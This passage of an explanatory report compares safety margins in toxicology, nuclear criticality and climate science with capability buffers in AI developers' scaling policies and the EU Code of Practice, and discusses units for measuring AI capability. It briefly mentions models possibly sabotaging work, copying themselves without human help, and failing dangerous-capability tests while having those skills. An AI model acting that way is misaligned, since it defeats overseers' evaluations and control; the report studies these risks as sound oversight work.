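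Sims therefore arrived at a starting dose of 0.001, a hundredth of what the volunteers received and 50,000 times below the monkeys' no-effect level. No conventional uncertainty factor is that large. Even the 3,000 at which toxicologists are supposed to give up would have produced a dose of 0.017, about 17 times too high by this method. (Attarwala writes that the developers had already considered the minimum effect when they chose 0.1. The calculation by Sims makes that hard to believe, unless they did it very differently.)

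The new method also has weaknesses. Sims made the calculation after the accident, knowing which receptor mattered. The laboratory result came from the mouse antibody on which TGN1412 was based, and nobody knew how the two antibodies compared in strength. The method also needs a test in which human cells react as they would in the body. Researchers obtained strong cytokine release from human blood cells only when they fixed the antibody to a surface before exposing the cells to it. Sims warned that there was "no simple algorithm" for the approach.

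Basing the first human dose on the minimum expected effect has nevertheless become common for drugs that stimulate the immune system. *Immunocytokines in cancer* recommends relying mainly on this method for such drugs, while also using the animal data. The two methods can give similar doses. For a later cancer antibody, *Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974* reports 4.9 nanograms per kilogram from the minimum effect and 3.2 from the animals' no-effect level with a safety factor of ten. The antibody's developers started at 3. TGN1412 returned to human trials in 2014, at much lower doses.

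A low first dose only postpones the danger because, as Sims noted, later doses must at some stage enter the range where the drug acts. How researchers increase the dose therefore matters too, and the dosing in the London trial was careless. The infusions were ten minutes apart, so the eighth volunteer's began 70 minutes after the first, but severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after an infusion. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, the expert group that investigated the accident recommended giving such drugs to one person first and waiting. EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, the European medicines regulator's advice on first trials in people, now covers dose increases and the maximum dose as well as the starting dose.

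### Approaching a critical mass step by step

Criticality specialists have a more exact way to approach a danger point they have not located. They know that k-effective must stay below 1, but they may not know how much material would raise it to 1 in a new arrangement. They place a neutron source in the material, add fuel a little at a time and count the neutrons after each addition.

If the source releases *S* neutrons in each generation, *k* × *S* neutrons survive from the generation before, *k*² × *S* from the one before that, and so on. When k is below 1, the total settles at:

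*S × (1 + k + k² + k³ + ...) = S ÷ (1 − k)*

The multiplication is therefore 1 ÷ (1 − k), which is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Because a number that grows toward infinity is hard to extrapolate, specialists plot its inverse, 1 − k, which falls to zero at the critical point. They draw a line through the last two results and read off where it reaches zero.

The table applies this to a bare sphere with an infinite k of 1.6, using the simplified formula for k from the earlier discussion of mass limits. The true critical mass is 20 kilograms, but the experimenter does not know that.

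| Mass (kg) | Neutron count, relative to the source alone | Inverse | Predicted critical mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 2.75 | 0.363 | |
| 10.0 | 5.54 | 0.181 | 14.9 |
| 12.4 | 8.10 | 0.123 | 17.6 |
| 14.9 | 13.3 | 0.075 | 18.8 |
| 16.8 | 22.6 | 0.044 | 19.5 |

The first prediction comes from the results at 5 and 10 kilograms. Between them, the inverse fell by 0.0365 per kilogram. At that rate, the remaining 0.181 would fall to zero, the critical point, after another 4.9 kilograms. Under a common rule, the experimenter may add at most half that amount, about 2.4 kilograms, before counting again and making a new prediction.

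All the predictions in the table are too low, which is the safe direction, but predictions can also be too high. A counter very close to the source mostly registers neutrons that come straight from it, so the inverse hardly falls at first and then drops steeply near the end. Counting too early has a similar effect, because the neutron population takes longer to settle as k approaches 1. The rule of half protects against these errors as long as the predicted distance is less than twice the true one. It amounts to a safety factor of 2 on the remaining distance, which the experimenter reapplies at every step.

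Enrico Fermi's team used this approach in 1942 to build the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1. They stacked graphite blocks and lumps of uranium in layers, with strips of cadmium inside to absorb neutrons. As the pile grew, they took the cadmium out at intervals, measured the neutrons and put it back. Fermi plotted a quantity closely related to the inverse count, which would also reach zero at the critical size. The plotted line would reach zero at the 56th layer. The team added a 57th layer on the night of 1 December and left the cadmium in place.

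The next day George Weil, a physicist on the team, drew the last control rod out in stages. Each time the count rose and levelled off, and Fermi checked the new level against his slide-rule prediction before ordering the next move. That afternoon the count kept rising without levelling off, which meant the pile had passed the critical point. Fermi let it run for a few minutes, at about half a watt, and had the safety rods put back.

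The approach worked because Fermi knew from theory exactly how the count should change as the pile neared the critical point, and because he could make each step small and reverse it. An accident at Los Alamos in August 1945 shows the danger of losing control of a step. Harry Daghlian was stacking bricks that reflect neutrons around a plutonium core. His counters showed that one more brick would make the core supercritical, but as he moved the brick away, it slipped from his hand and fell onto the stack, and the resulting radiation killed him less than a month later.

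The signal must also come before the harm. In a pilot study of fialuridine, a hepatitis B drug, doctors treated 43 patients for two or four weeks and noticed no signs of liver damage at the time. According to Attarwala, a patient in the next trial suddenly developed severe liver damage in the 13th week. The researchers took every patient off the drug, but seven more fell seriously ill and five of them died. Smaller doses and pauses of a few weeks would have given no warning of an injury that took three months to appear.

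### The cautious end of a range

Scientists cannot find the danger point for the ice sheets by adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere in small, reversible steps and watching the effect. In 2009 the Swedish environmental scientist Johan Rockström and his colleagues proposed estimating a range within which such a danger point probably lies, which they called the zone of uncertainty, and setting the limit at its lower end. They called these limits planetary boundaries and listed nine processes that ought to have one.

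The planetary boundary for climate change is based on evidence from the distant past. The Earth seems to have been largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 parts per million, give or take 100. That gave a zone of uncertainty from 350 to 550, with the boundary set at the lower end. A 2015 update lowered the top of the zone to 450, which left the boundary at 350.

The size of this margin depends on the baseline. The boundary of 350 parts per million is 22% below the middle of the original zone when measured from zero, but 59% below it when measured as a rise from the pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million.

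Atmospheric carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm in the late 1980s. It had reached 387 ppm by 2009, when the 350 ppm boundary was proposed, and is now above 420 ppm. The boundary came too late to prevent the crossing, so it marked a level to return to.

A limit set at the lower end of a range becomes stricter as ignorance widens the range, which is a clear advantage over a no-effect level, whose value tends to be higher when the animal study is small and careless. The advantage disappears if overconfident experts draw the range too narrowly, because the danger point may then lie below it.

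Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that a danger point exists. In a 2012 review for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, Linus Blomqvist, Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger argued that six of the nine processes, including land use and freshwater use, have no global tipping point. In their view, harm from these processes grows gradually and differs from place to place, so a single worldwide limit is a choice about how much harm to accept. Rockström and his colleagues had acknowledged that some of the processes lack a known global threshold, but defended limiting them to protect the Earth's resilience.

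The criticism is fair for land and water but weaker for carbon dioxide, since ice sheets do appear to have thresholds. However, the evidence for these comes from changes over very long periods, and it does not show how long carbon dioxide can stay above 350 parts per million before melting becomes unavoidable. The climate scientist Myles Allen separately objected that a limit on long-term concentration was aimed at the wrong quantity, because peak warming depends mainly on the total carbon people emit.

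### What each practice requires

Declining to set a limit requires the least, only enough data to show that the data are inadequate and a rule about what happens next. Calculating a margin of exposure requires an animal study with a measurable effect and a decent estimate of how much people take in. Basing a starting dose on the minimum effect requires a known mechanism and human cells to test it in. Approaching a danger point in steps requires a signal that changes predictably and early enough for people to stop. Setting a limit at the cautious end of a range requires evidence that a danger point exists and lies within that range.

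## What capability buffers have AI developers and regulators adopted?

AI's closest equivalent to a numerical safety factor appeared in September 2023, when Anthropic designed its tests to give a warning roughly sixfold before the level of concern. Anthropic dropped the figure 13 months later because it could not confidently predict how large the gap was. The rules that developers and regulators have written since then mostly call for a gap without specifying its size.

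### Why six had to exceed four

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models were then at level 2. A level 3 model would either make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model triggered the warning for level 3 and the company did not yet have stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

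Developers train models in large steps and careful tests take time, so a model could pass a limit before anyone noticed. Anthropic therefore planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern.

Suppose that level lies at 600 units of effective compute, so the tests trigger at 100. A model with 99 units passes. The next test comes at almost 400 units, when the model's effective compute can still grow by half before it reaches 600. The table shows what happens with smaller buffers after a similarly narrow pass.

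| Buffer | Tests trigger at | Next test after a narrow pass | Growth left before 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100 | 400 | 1.5-fold |
| 4 | 150 | 600 | None |
| 3 | 200 | 800 | Already a third over |

In the worst case, the growth left between the first warning and the level of concern is the buffer divided by the interval between tests. With a fourfold buffer and tests at every fourfold increase, the first warning could come at the level of concern. Anthropic wanted to keep training while its staff ran the tests, so it needed a larger buffer.

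The company also planned to test every three months, because staff keep finding better ways to prompt a model, fine-tune it and give it tools. It later informally estimated that these improvements equal a threefold rise in effective compute each year, or about 1.32-fold every three months. If none of them were included in the fourfold count, effective compute could grow about 5.3-fold (4 × 1.32) between tests, which is just within the sixfold buffer.

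### From a factor of six to a test score

Anthropic had to decide which test score would trigger a warning. For autonomy, it listed five sample tasks, such as adding a feature to web software, each meant to take an expert about two to eight hours. The model would get ten tries at each task and pass if it succeeded once, because Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeds much more often. The warning would trigger if the model passed at least half the tasks, or three of the five.

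This rule is less sensitive than it looks, because a model that succeeds in 10% of tries still has a 35% chance of failing all ten tries. The table assumes that the five tasks are equally hard and that tries are independent.

| Success rate per try | Chance of passing a task | Chance of triggering the warning |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

A model with a 10% success rate on every task would therefore escape the warning about one time in four. With 20 tasks, it would escape about one time in 20. (Anthropic called the five tasks placeholders and expected to change them.)

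Anthropic described 50% as a conservative threshold that put the buffer into practice. But the same document also uses 50% success on these tasks to define the autonomy half of level 3, and one score cannot be both the level of concern and a warning sixfold below it. The two uses could be consistent if the real concern was full self-replication in the outside world, since Anthropic meant the tasks to be simpler precursors of that. There would then be a gap, but nobody had measured it. To show that it was sixfold, staff would have needed to know how scores rise with effective compute and what a dangerous model would score, and they had no dangerous model to test.

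If a warning triggered and the level 3 protections were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and investigate:

- If the model turned out to be close to level 3, training would stay paused until the protections were in place.
- If the model had already passed level 3, staff would lock down its weights, and senior managers would consider deleting them.
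- If the test had been too cautious, with a buffer larger than six, staff could write new tests, update the policy and carry on.

The last option is reasonable when a test is poor, but it also lets a company with an expensive model on hold decide whether its own margin was too wide.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger, extended the testing interval from three months to six and removed the sixfold buffer. The three-month schedule had led staff to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly, and the latest round had still finished three days late. Anthropic informally estimated that six months of improved techniques are equivalent to about a 1.7-fold increase. In the worst case, a model could therefore grow by 4 × 1.7, or nearly sevenfold, between tests, which is more than the old buffer would have covered.

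Anthropic (2026) also reviewed its first year under the policy and acknowledged on its policy updates page that its tests in one domain were "not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities rose smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

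The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the general reason, which is that the science of evaluations is "not currently mature enough" to say with confidence what the buffer should be. Staff now had to make informal forecasts of how far scores would rise before the next round of tests. (At the pace of scaling that Anthropic estimated for 2018 to 2024, about 35-fold a year, a sixfold gap would have lasted roughly six months.)

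Anthropic also changed the threshold from which it had measured the buffer. It decided that the autonomous abilities it had chosen in 2023 would not require level 3 safeguards, and made them a checkpoint that leads to further testing. The original threshold had been too low, so the error was on the safe side. But the change shows how far a developer's view of the danger level can shift in a year, and the next correction could reveal that a threshold was too high.

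### When staff cannot rule out a threshold

The October 2024 revision replaced the fixed gap with a burden of proof, which Anthropic kept in its 2025 versions. Staff had to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, even if someone applied widely available techniques to it. They were supposed to leave headroom in case a customer fine-tuned the model, or a thief stole and improved it, in the months after the test. If they could not make the case, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. For a model just below a threshold, a designated officer could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

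A rule like this gives developers an incentive to test well, because poor tests leave more doubt, which brings stricter safeguards sooner. In toxicology, by contrast, a careless animal study tends to raise the no-effect level. Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 safeguards. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that it had.

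The policy's weakness is that it never defines how far below a threshold is "sufficiently" far. The chief executive and the designated officer decide, and an outsider can't tell how much doubt would change their decision.

The decision also became harder as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic conceded that this ability was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, without relying on the finding that the model was below the threshold.

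### What remains of the buffer in 2026

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no numerical buffer and no fourfold trigger for tests.

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of assessments | Every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months | After a fourfold rise or six months | A risk report every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable models |
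| Gap below the threshold | Sixfold | "Sufficiently far", with no number | No general requirement |
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training | Use interim measures or, failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards; other pauses are optional |

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that if one developer stopped to add safeguards while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. This is an argument against stopping alone, and it would apply to a sixfold buffer, a twofold buffer or none. Anthropic also believes it can't yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold.

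The definitions still provide some early warning. The threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic observes AI doubling the pace of progress or expects it to, so the company can declare the threshold met before any model qualifies. Anthropic also suggests in the document that earlier thresholds with lighter safeguards may be sensible, but it does not set any. In July it clarified that it would not count the threshold as met if progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

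METR examined this threshold with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's related investigation found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is a doubling, so the data are consistent with Anthropic being well short of it or well past it. Outsiders cannot easily narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a roadmap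 for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Five days after the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expected future models and overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that, according to a document about Anthropic's newest released model dated one day earlier, that model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, and counting future models provides some lead time. But if METR's suspicion is right, the declaration came almost four months after the models had crossed the threshold.

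Meeting the threshold leads to stronger safeguards and an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers such models, but it does not oblige Anthropic to stop. A buffer below such a threshold would give the company time to prepare these measures, but would not prevent it from reaching the capability.

Later in November Anthropic adopted a buffer measured in days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the company's chief executive, set out principles for legislation and steps the company had already taken. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, with the option of an extension. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. The comparison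 is apt with respect to speed, because a waiting period slows the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, but the wait does not set a level of capability at which the cycle has to stop.

### Google DeepMind's alerts and OpenAI's precautions

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, also used a factor of six, but to set how often models would be tested. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised early warning tests with an adequate safety buffer but didn't specify the buffer's size. By the calculation in Anthropic's policy, the buffer would have had to be larger than sixfold.

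The 2025 versions of the framework drop the sixfold interval and rely on an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or lower the threshold. The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level therefore depends on a forecast, which can underestimate the pace of progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level but that a revised model might do so within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

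The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of danger. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes, and also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI has repeatedly treated models as High because it could not rule out that they had reached that level. It did so in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyberattacks.

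On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, and two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers has access to the full capability.

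The precaution gave OpenAI about three and a half weeks of tighter controls before it settled the classification. But the rule applies only once staff are unsure, and they became unsure about a model that already existed, whereas the Critical level is supposed to bring safeguards during development. An early enough test could have given more notice, although only seven months passed between OpenAI's first precautionary High rating for cyberattacks and its first Critical one.

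### The European Union's margin without a number

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define levels of risk, mainly in terms of capability, and to decide whether the risk from a model is acceptable. They have to include a safety margin in that decision. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and take account of three sources of error:

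- The model or its uses may change, for instance because its capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to draw out everything the model can do.
- The safeguards may fail, for instance because users find ways around them.

This list resembles a toxicologist's list of gaps in the evidence, but its items have no default values. The Code also doesn't explain how to combine them. One developer could make a separate allowance for each item and multiply the allowances, while another could set a single threshold and explain why it is cautious enough. Both would have some margin, and regulators would have to decide whether it was "appropriate".

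Measure 7.2 makes the decision easier to check. In the report they send to the EU's AI Office for each model, signatories must justify why the risk is acceptable, give details of the margin, and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The public may see only a summary, or nothing if publication isn't needed to assess or reduce the risk. A developer could therefore have given the AI Office a figure that outsiders haven't seen. In public documents, the closest thing to a stated margin still seems to be Anthropic's sixfold buffer, which the company could not verify.

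### Outside gradings and proposals

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the October 2024 revision. It objected that the company had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with more qualitative descriptions. The objection is reasonable, because outsiders can check a test score against a fixed threshold far more easily than they can check a judgement that a model is far enough below it. However, Anthropic had just admitted that one of its precise numbers had little basis. SaferAI's 2025 assessment scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8% and 35%, and found that few companies stated their risk tolerance in numbers. Without a numerical tolerance, a developer cannot work out how large its margin should be.

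The Berkeley paper *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* would avoid the problem by setting thresholds well below expert level, such as at the halfway point mentioned earlier. Developers can test against such a threshold without a better theory of where harm begins. But a model at the halfway point on a test may be a long way from expert ability in one field and a few months from it in another.

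A 2026 proposal is modeled on banks' capital buffers. Under international rules, a bank must fund at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets with its own highest-quality capital and is expected to hold another 2.5%. A bank that uses part of the extra 2.5% can stay open but faces limits on dividends and bonuses that tighten as the buffer shrinks. Regulators can also require up to about 2.5% more during a credit boom, when risks are building up.

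Both features would be useful for AI. Restrictions could tighten gradually as a model moved through the buffer, and the buffer could widen when capabilities were rising quickly. This would avoid the all-or-nothing choice that Anthropic's 2023 policy created when a warning triggered before safeguards were ready. But AI capabilities are harder to measure than bank capital. Accountants may disagree about the value of a loan, but they have a common unit for assets and losses, and regulators can look at how much capital banks lost in past crises.

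## In what units could a capability buffer be measured, and how large are the errors it must cover?

A rule that kept AI models "ten times below" a capability threshold would need a common unit, as bank capital has, and "ten times" would have to mean something in that unit.

### Why "ten times below" needs a true zero

The ratio of two Celsius or Fahrenheit temperatures doesn't show how many times hotter one is than the other, because both scales put zero at an arbitrary point. A day at 20°C has twice the Celsius reading of a day at 10°C, but in Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, a ratio of only 1.36. Differences can be compared, since the step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C on either scale. Statisticians call this kind of scale an interval scale, and *Interval scaling* (2021), an entry in a glossary of psychological measurement, also uses temperature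 as its example.

On a ratio scale, zero means none of the quantity being measured. *Ratio scale/scaling*, from the same glossary, gives weight and duration as examples. A person who weighs 70 kilograms is twice as heavy as one who weighs 35, and the ratio is the same in pounds. An ordinal scale gives only the order, like the finishing places in a race.

A safety factor needs a ratio scale, such as the force on a girder in engineering or the dose in milligrams in toxicology. An additive margin needs only an interval scale. With an ordinal scale, a regulator could require new models to rank below a reference model, but couldn't specify how far below.

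Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has at best an ordinal scale for capability, and that benchmark results can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better.

### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. A model that scores zero on a hard test may still be able to do a great deal. Lewis adds that a small increase in score can reflect a large increase in ability, or the reverse. For a task like making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative, and raising the rate further would matter much less.

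Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve relating general capability to the score on each benchmark. The curve is nearly flat close to 0% and 100%, where models of very different ability get similar scores. The change in capability behind a tenfold cut in score therefore depends on the starting score. On a standard logistic curve, going from 50% to 5% covers 2.9 units of capability, while going from 95% to 9.5% covers 5.2. Epoch AI also reports that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. If a limit were written as a score, it would soon be impossible to use it to tell models apart.

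The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids saturation by combining 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is from models that have taken several of them, and gives more credit for doing well on the hard ones. The scale has no natural zero and no maximum, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A tenth of GPT-5's score therefore depends on the numbers Epoch AI chose. It is 15 on the present scale, but if Epoch AI had set the two models at 30 and 50, it would have been 5, which corresponds to 105 on the present scale.

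An additive margin in ECI points makes more sense, because the index is designed so that ten points represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, though Lewis would dispute that it achieves this. However, Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if nobody has retested it. A highly specialised model can also have a low score while being very capable in its own field, so a model built for cyberattacks might stay well under a general limit.

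### Effective compute

Computation has a true zero, so a regulator can meaningfully ask for a model with a sixth of another's effective compute. Anthropic chose effective compute as the unit for its 2023 buffer. But effective compute includes better methods, which nobody can count directly, so the company planned to infer it from a test such as how well a model predicts unseen text. According to Zvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI has since published the history of its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and proposed using it to pace development.

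Ability can improve without much change in either number. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reports that the year's gains on hard questions came largely without larger training runs. Developers had improved models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, rose from about 5% to about 25% in nine months. An adjustment for better methods could count that gain, but someone would first have to decide how much computation it is equivalent to.

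How long a gap in effective compute lasts depends on how fast developers are growing it:

*months = 12 × log(gap) ÷ log(growth per year)*

If developers use five times as much computation each year and their methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and closes a sixfold gap in about eight months. If efficiency instead improves sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold and closes the gap in just over six months. These rates are assumptions, but the results are close to the six months implied by Anthropic's estimate of growth.

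### Time horizon

METR proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Horizons can be compared as ratios, since a ten-hour task takes a person ten times as long as a one-hour task. But the same model can have very different horizons.

A model's time horizon depends partly on the success rate used to measure it. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a table drawn from METR's data, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. A developer could therefore appear to create a tenfold buffer just by comparing the 80% figure with a threshold set at 50%.

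The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The differences between kinds of work are larger. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. When Astra has to answer without writing out its reasoning, its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. A 40-hour week is 60 to 160 times as long.

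Figures for work inside AI companies are much lower again. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own researchers hand to AI. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the ECI were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam attributes the gap to benchmark designers needing tasks a computer can mark, which are tidier than real work.

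His comparison has weaknesses too, because its long horizons are inferred, not measured, and he had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Part of the gap also arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may do the same task up to ten times faster. Still, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* confirms that agents' success on real work is uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

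In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus rejects human time as a measure of difficulty altogether. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the measure but concedes, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that AI struggles with some tasks people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard. Time horizon is therefore a usable unit for a buffer only if the rule also fixes the tasks, the success rate and the people who set the times.

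(Money would be another unit with a true zero. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and human researchers achieve the same improvement. On one training problem, six models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. Two of them made no real progress, and a rule that multiplies or divides by zero is no use.)

### Lead time in months

Regulators mostly want a buffer to give them time to act, so months are the natural unit. AISI already compares models in months, and found that one open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best models by four to seven months in cyber ability. The lag was smaller on short exercises, where the model matched one from February 2026, than on long simulated attacks, where it matched one from November 2025.

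No test of a model can show how many months remain before its successors become dangerous. Testers have to measure something else and convert it to months using a forecast of the speed of progress, which can change. METR, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimated that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic had sized a buffer in points to last a year at the old pace, it would have lasted about six months at the new one, or between four and eight months across that interval.

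### Converting between the units

A tenfold gap in time horizon is about 3.3 doublings (2^3.3 ≈ 10). The table shows how long the gap would last at different measured rates of doubling.

| Horizon | Doubling time | A tenfold gap lasts |
|---|---|---|
| METR, recent models, as Faisal reports | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| METR, 80% success since late 2024, as AISI calculates | 4.2 months | 14 months |
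| METR, since 2023, new tasks | 4.3 months | 14 months |
| METR, since 2023, old tasks | 5.4 months | 18 months |
| METR, 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 23 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 16 months |
| AISI, cyber tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 27 months |

With the doubling time rounded to four months, the buffer is 13 months. The two rows for METR's models since 2023 cover largely the same systems, so changing the tasks alone changes the buffer by nearly four months.

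When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon, so a tenfold gap in horizon is about 17 points. Effective compute is harder to convert. If a sixfold gap in effective compute lasts six months and the horizon doubles every four months, the gap equals 1.5 doublings, or a 2.8-fold difference in horizon. With the older doubling time of seven months, it equals a 1.8-fold difference. Anthropic's estimate of compute growth covers 2018 to 2024, so the 1.8-fold figure fits that period better.

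### What testers fail to draw out

A buffer has to cover errors that make a model look less capable than it is, or than it soon will be. The most familiar is the elicitation gap, which METR measured in percentage points in its 2024 experiments, described earlier. AISI's newer tests show why it is hard to give a single number.

AISI allows a model 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per task in its main cyber tests. The limit keeps results comparable from year to year, but AISI acknowledges that it leads to underestimates of what models can do. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks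 on whole networks, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving with more.

The elicitation gap in these tests is therefore real, but no one has measured its upper limit. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy that testers can't truly put an upper bound on what a model can do. It also warned that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may fail a test of dangerous skills even though it has them.

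### Better tools after the test

A model can also become more capable after release, when people give it better prompts, tools and extra training. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and converted each gain into the increase in training computation that would have had the same effect. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These figures describe the models of the time, and the gains may overlap, so multiplying them could overstate the total.

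Anthropic's policy of the same year accounted for this by counting a model as level 3 if it could reach that level with further techniques costing less than 1% as much as its training. The company later estimated a threefold gain each year, which is lower than Davidson's figures for single techniques but describes the average pace across all of them.

Recent examples are hard to convert into a factor. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* reported in January 2025 that the best score on a test of fixing real software had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. It attributed much of the gain to the software around the models, but the models had changed too. AISI saw a clearer case in 2026, when a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a developer who tested only the earlier version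 would have missed this.

### Growth between tests and noise at the top

If the horizon doubles every four months and a regulator tests every six months, the horizon grows an average of 2.8-fold between tests. A single release can exceed the trend. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate of the horizon rose from 4.9 to 12 hours, a 2.4-fold increase compared with the 1.5-fold expected from the trend.

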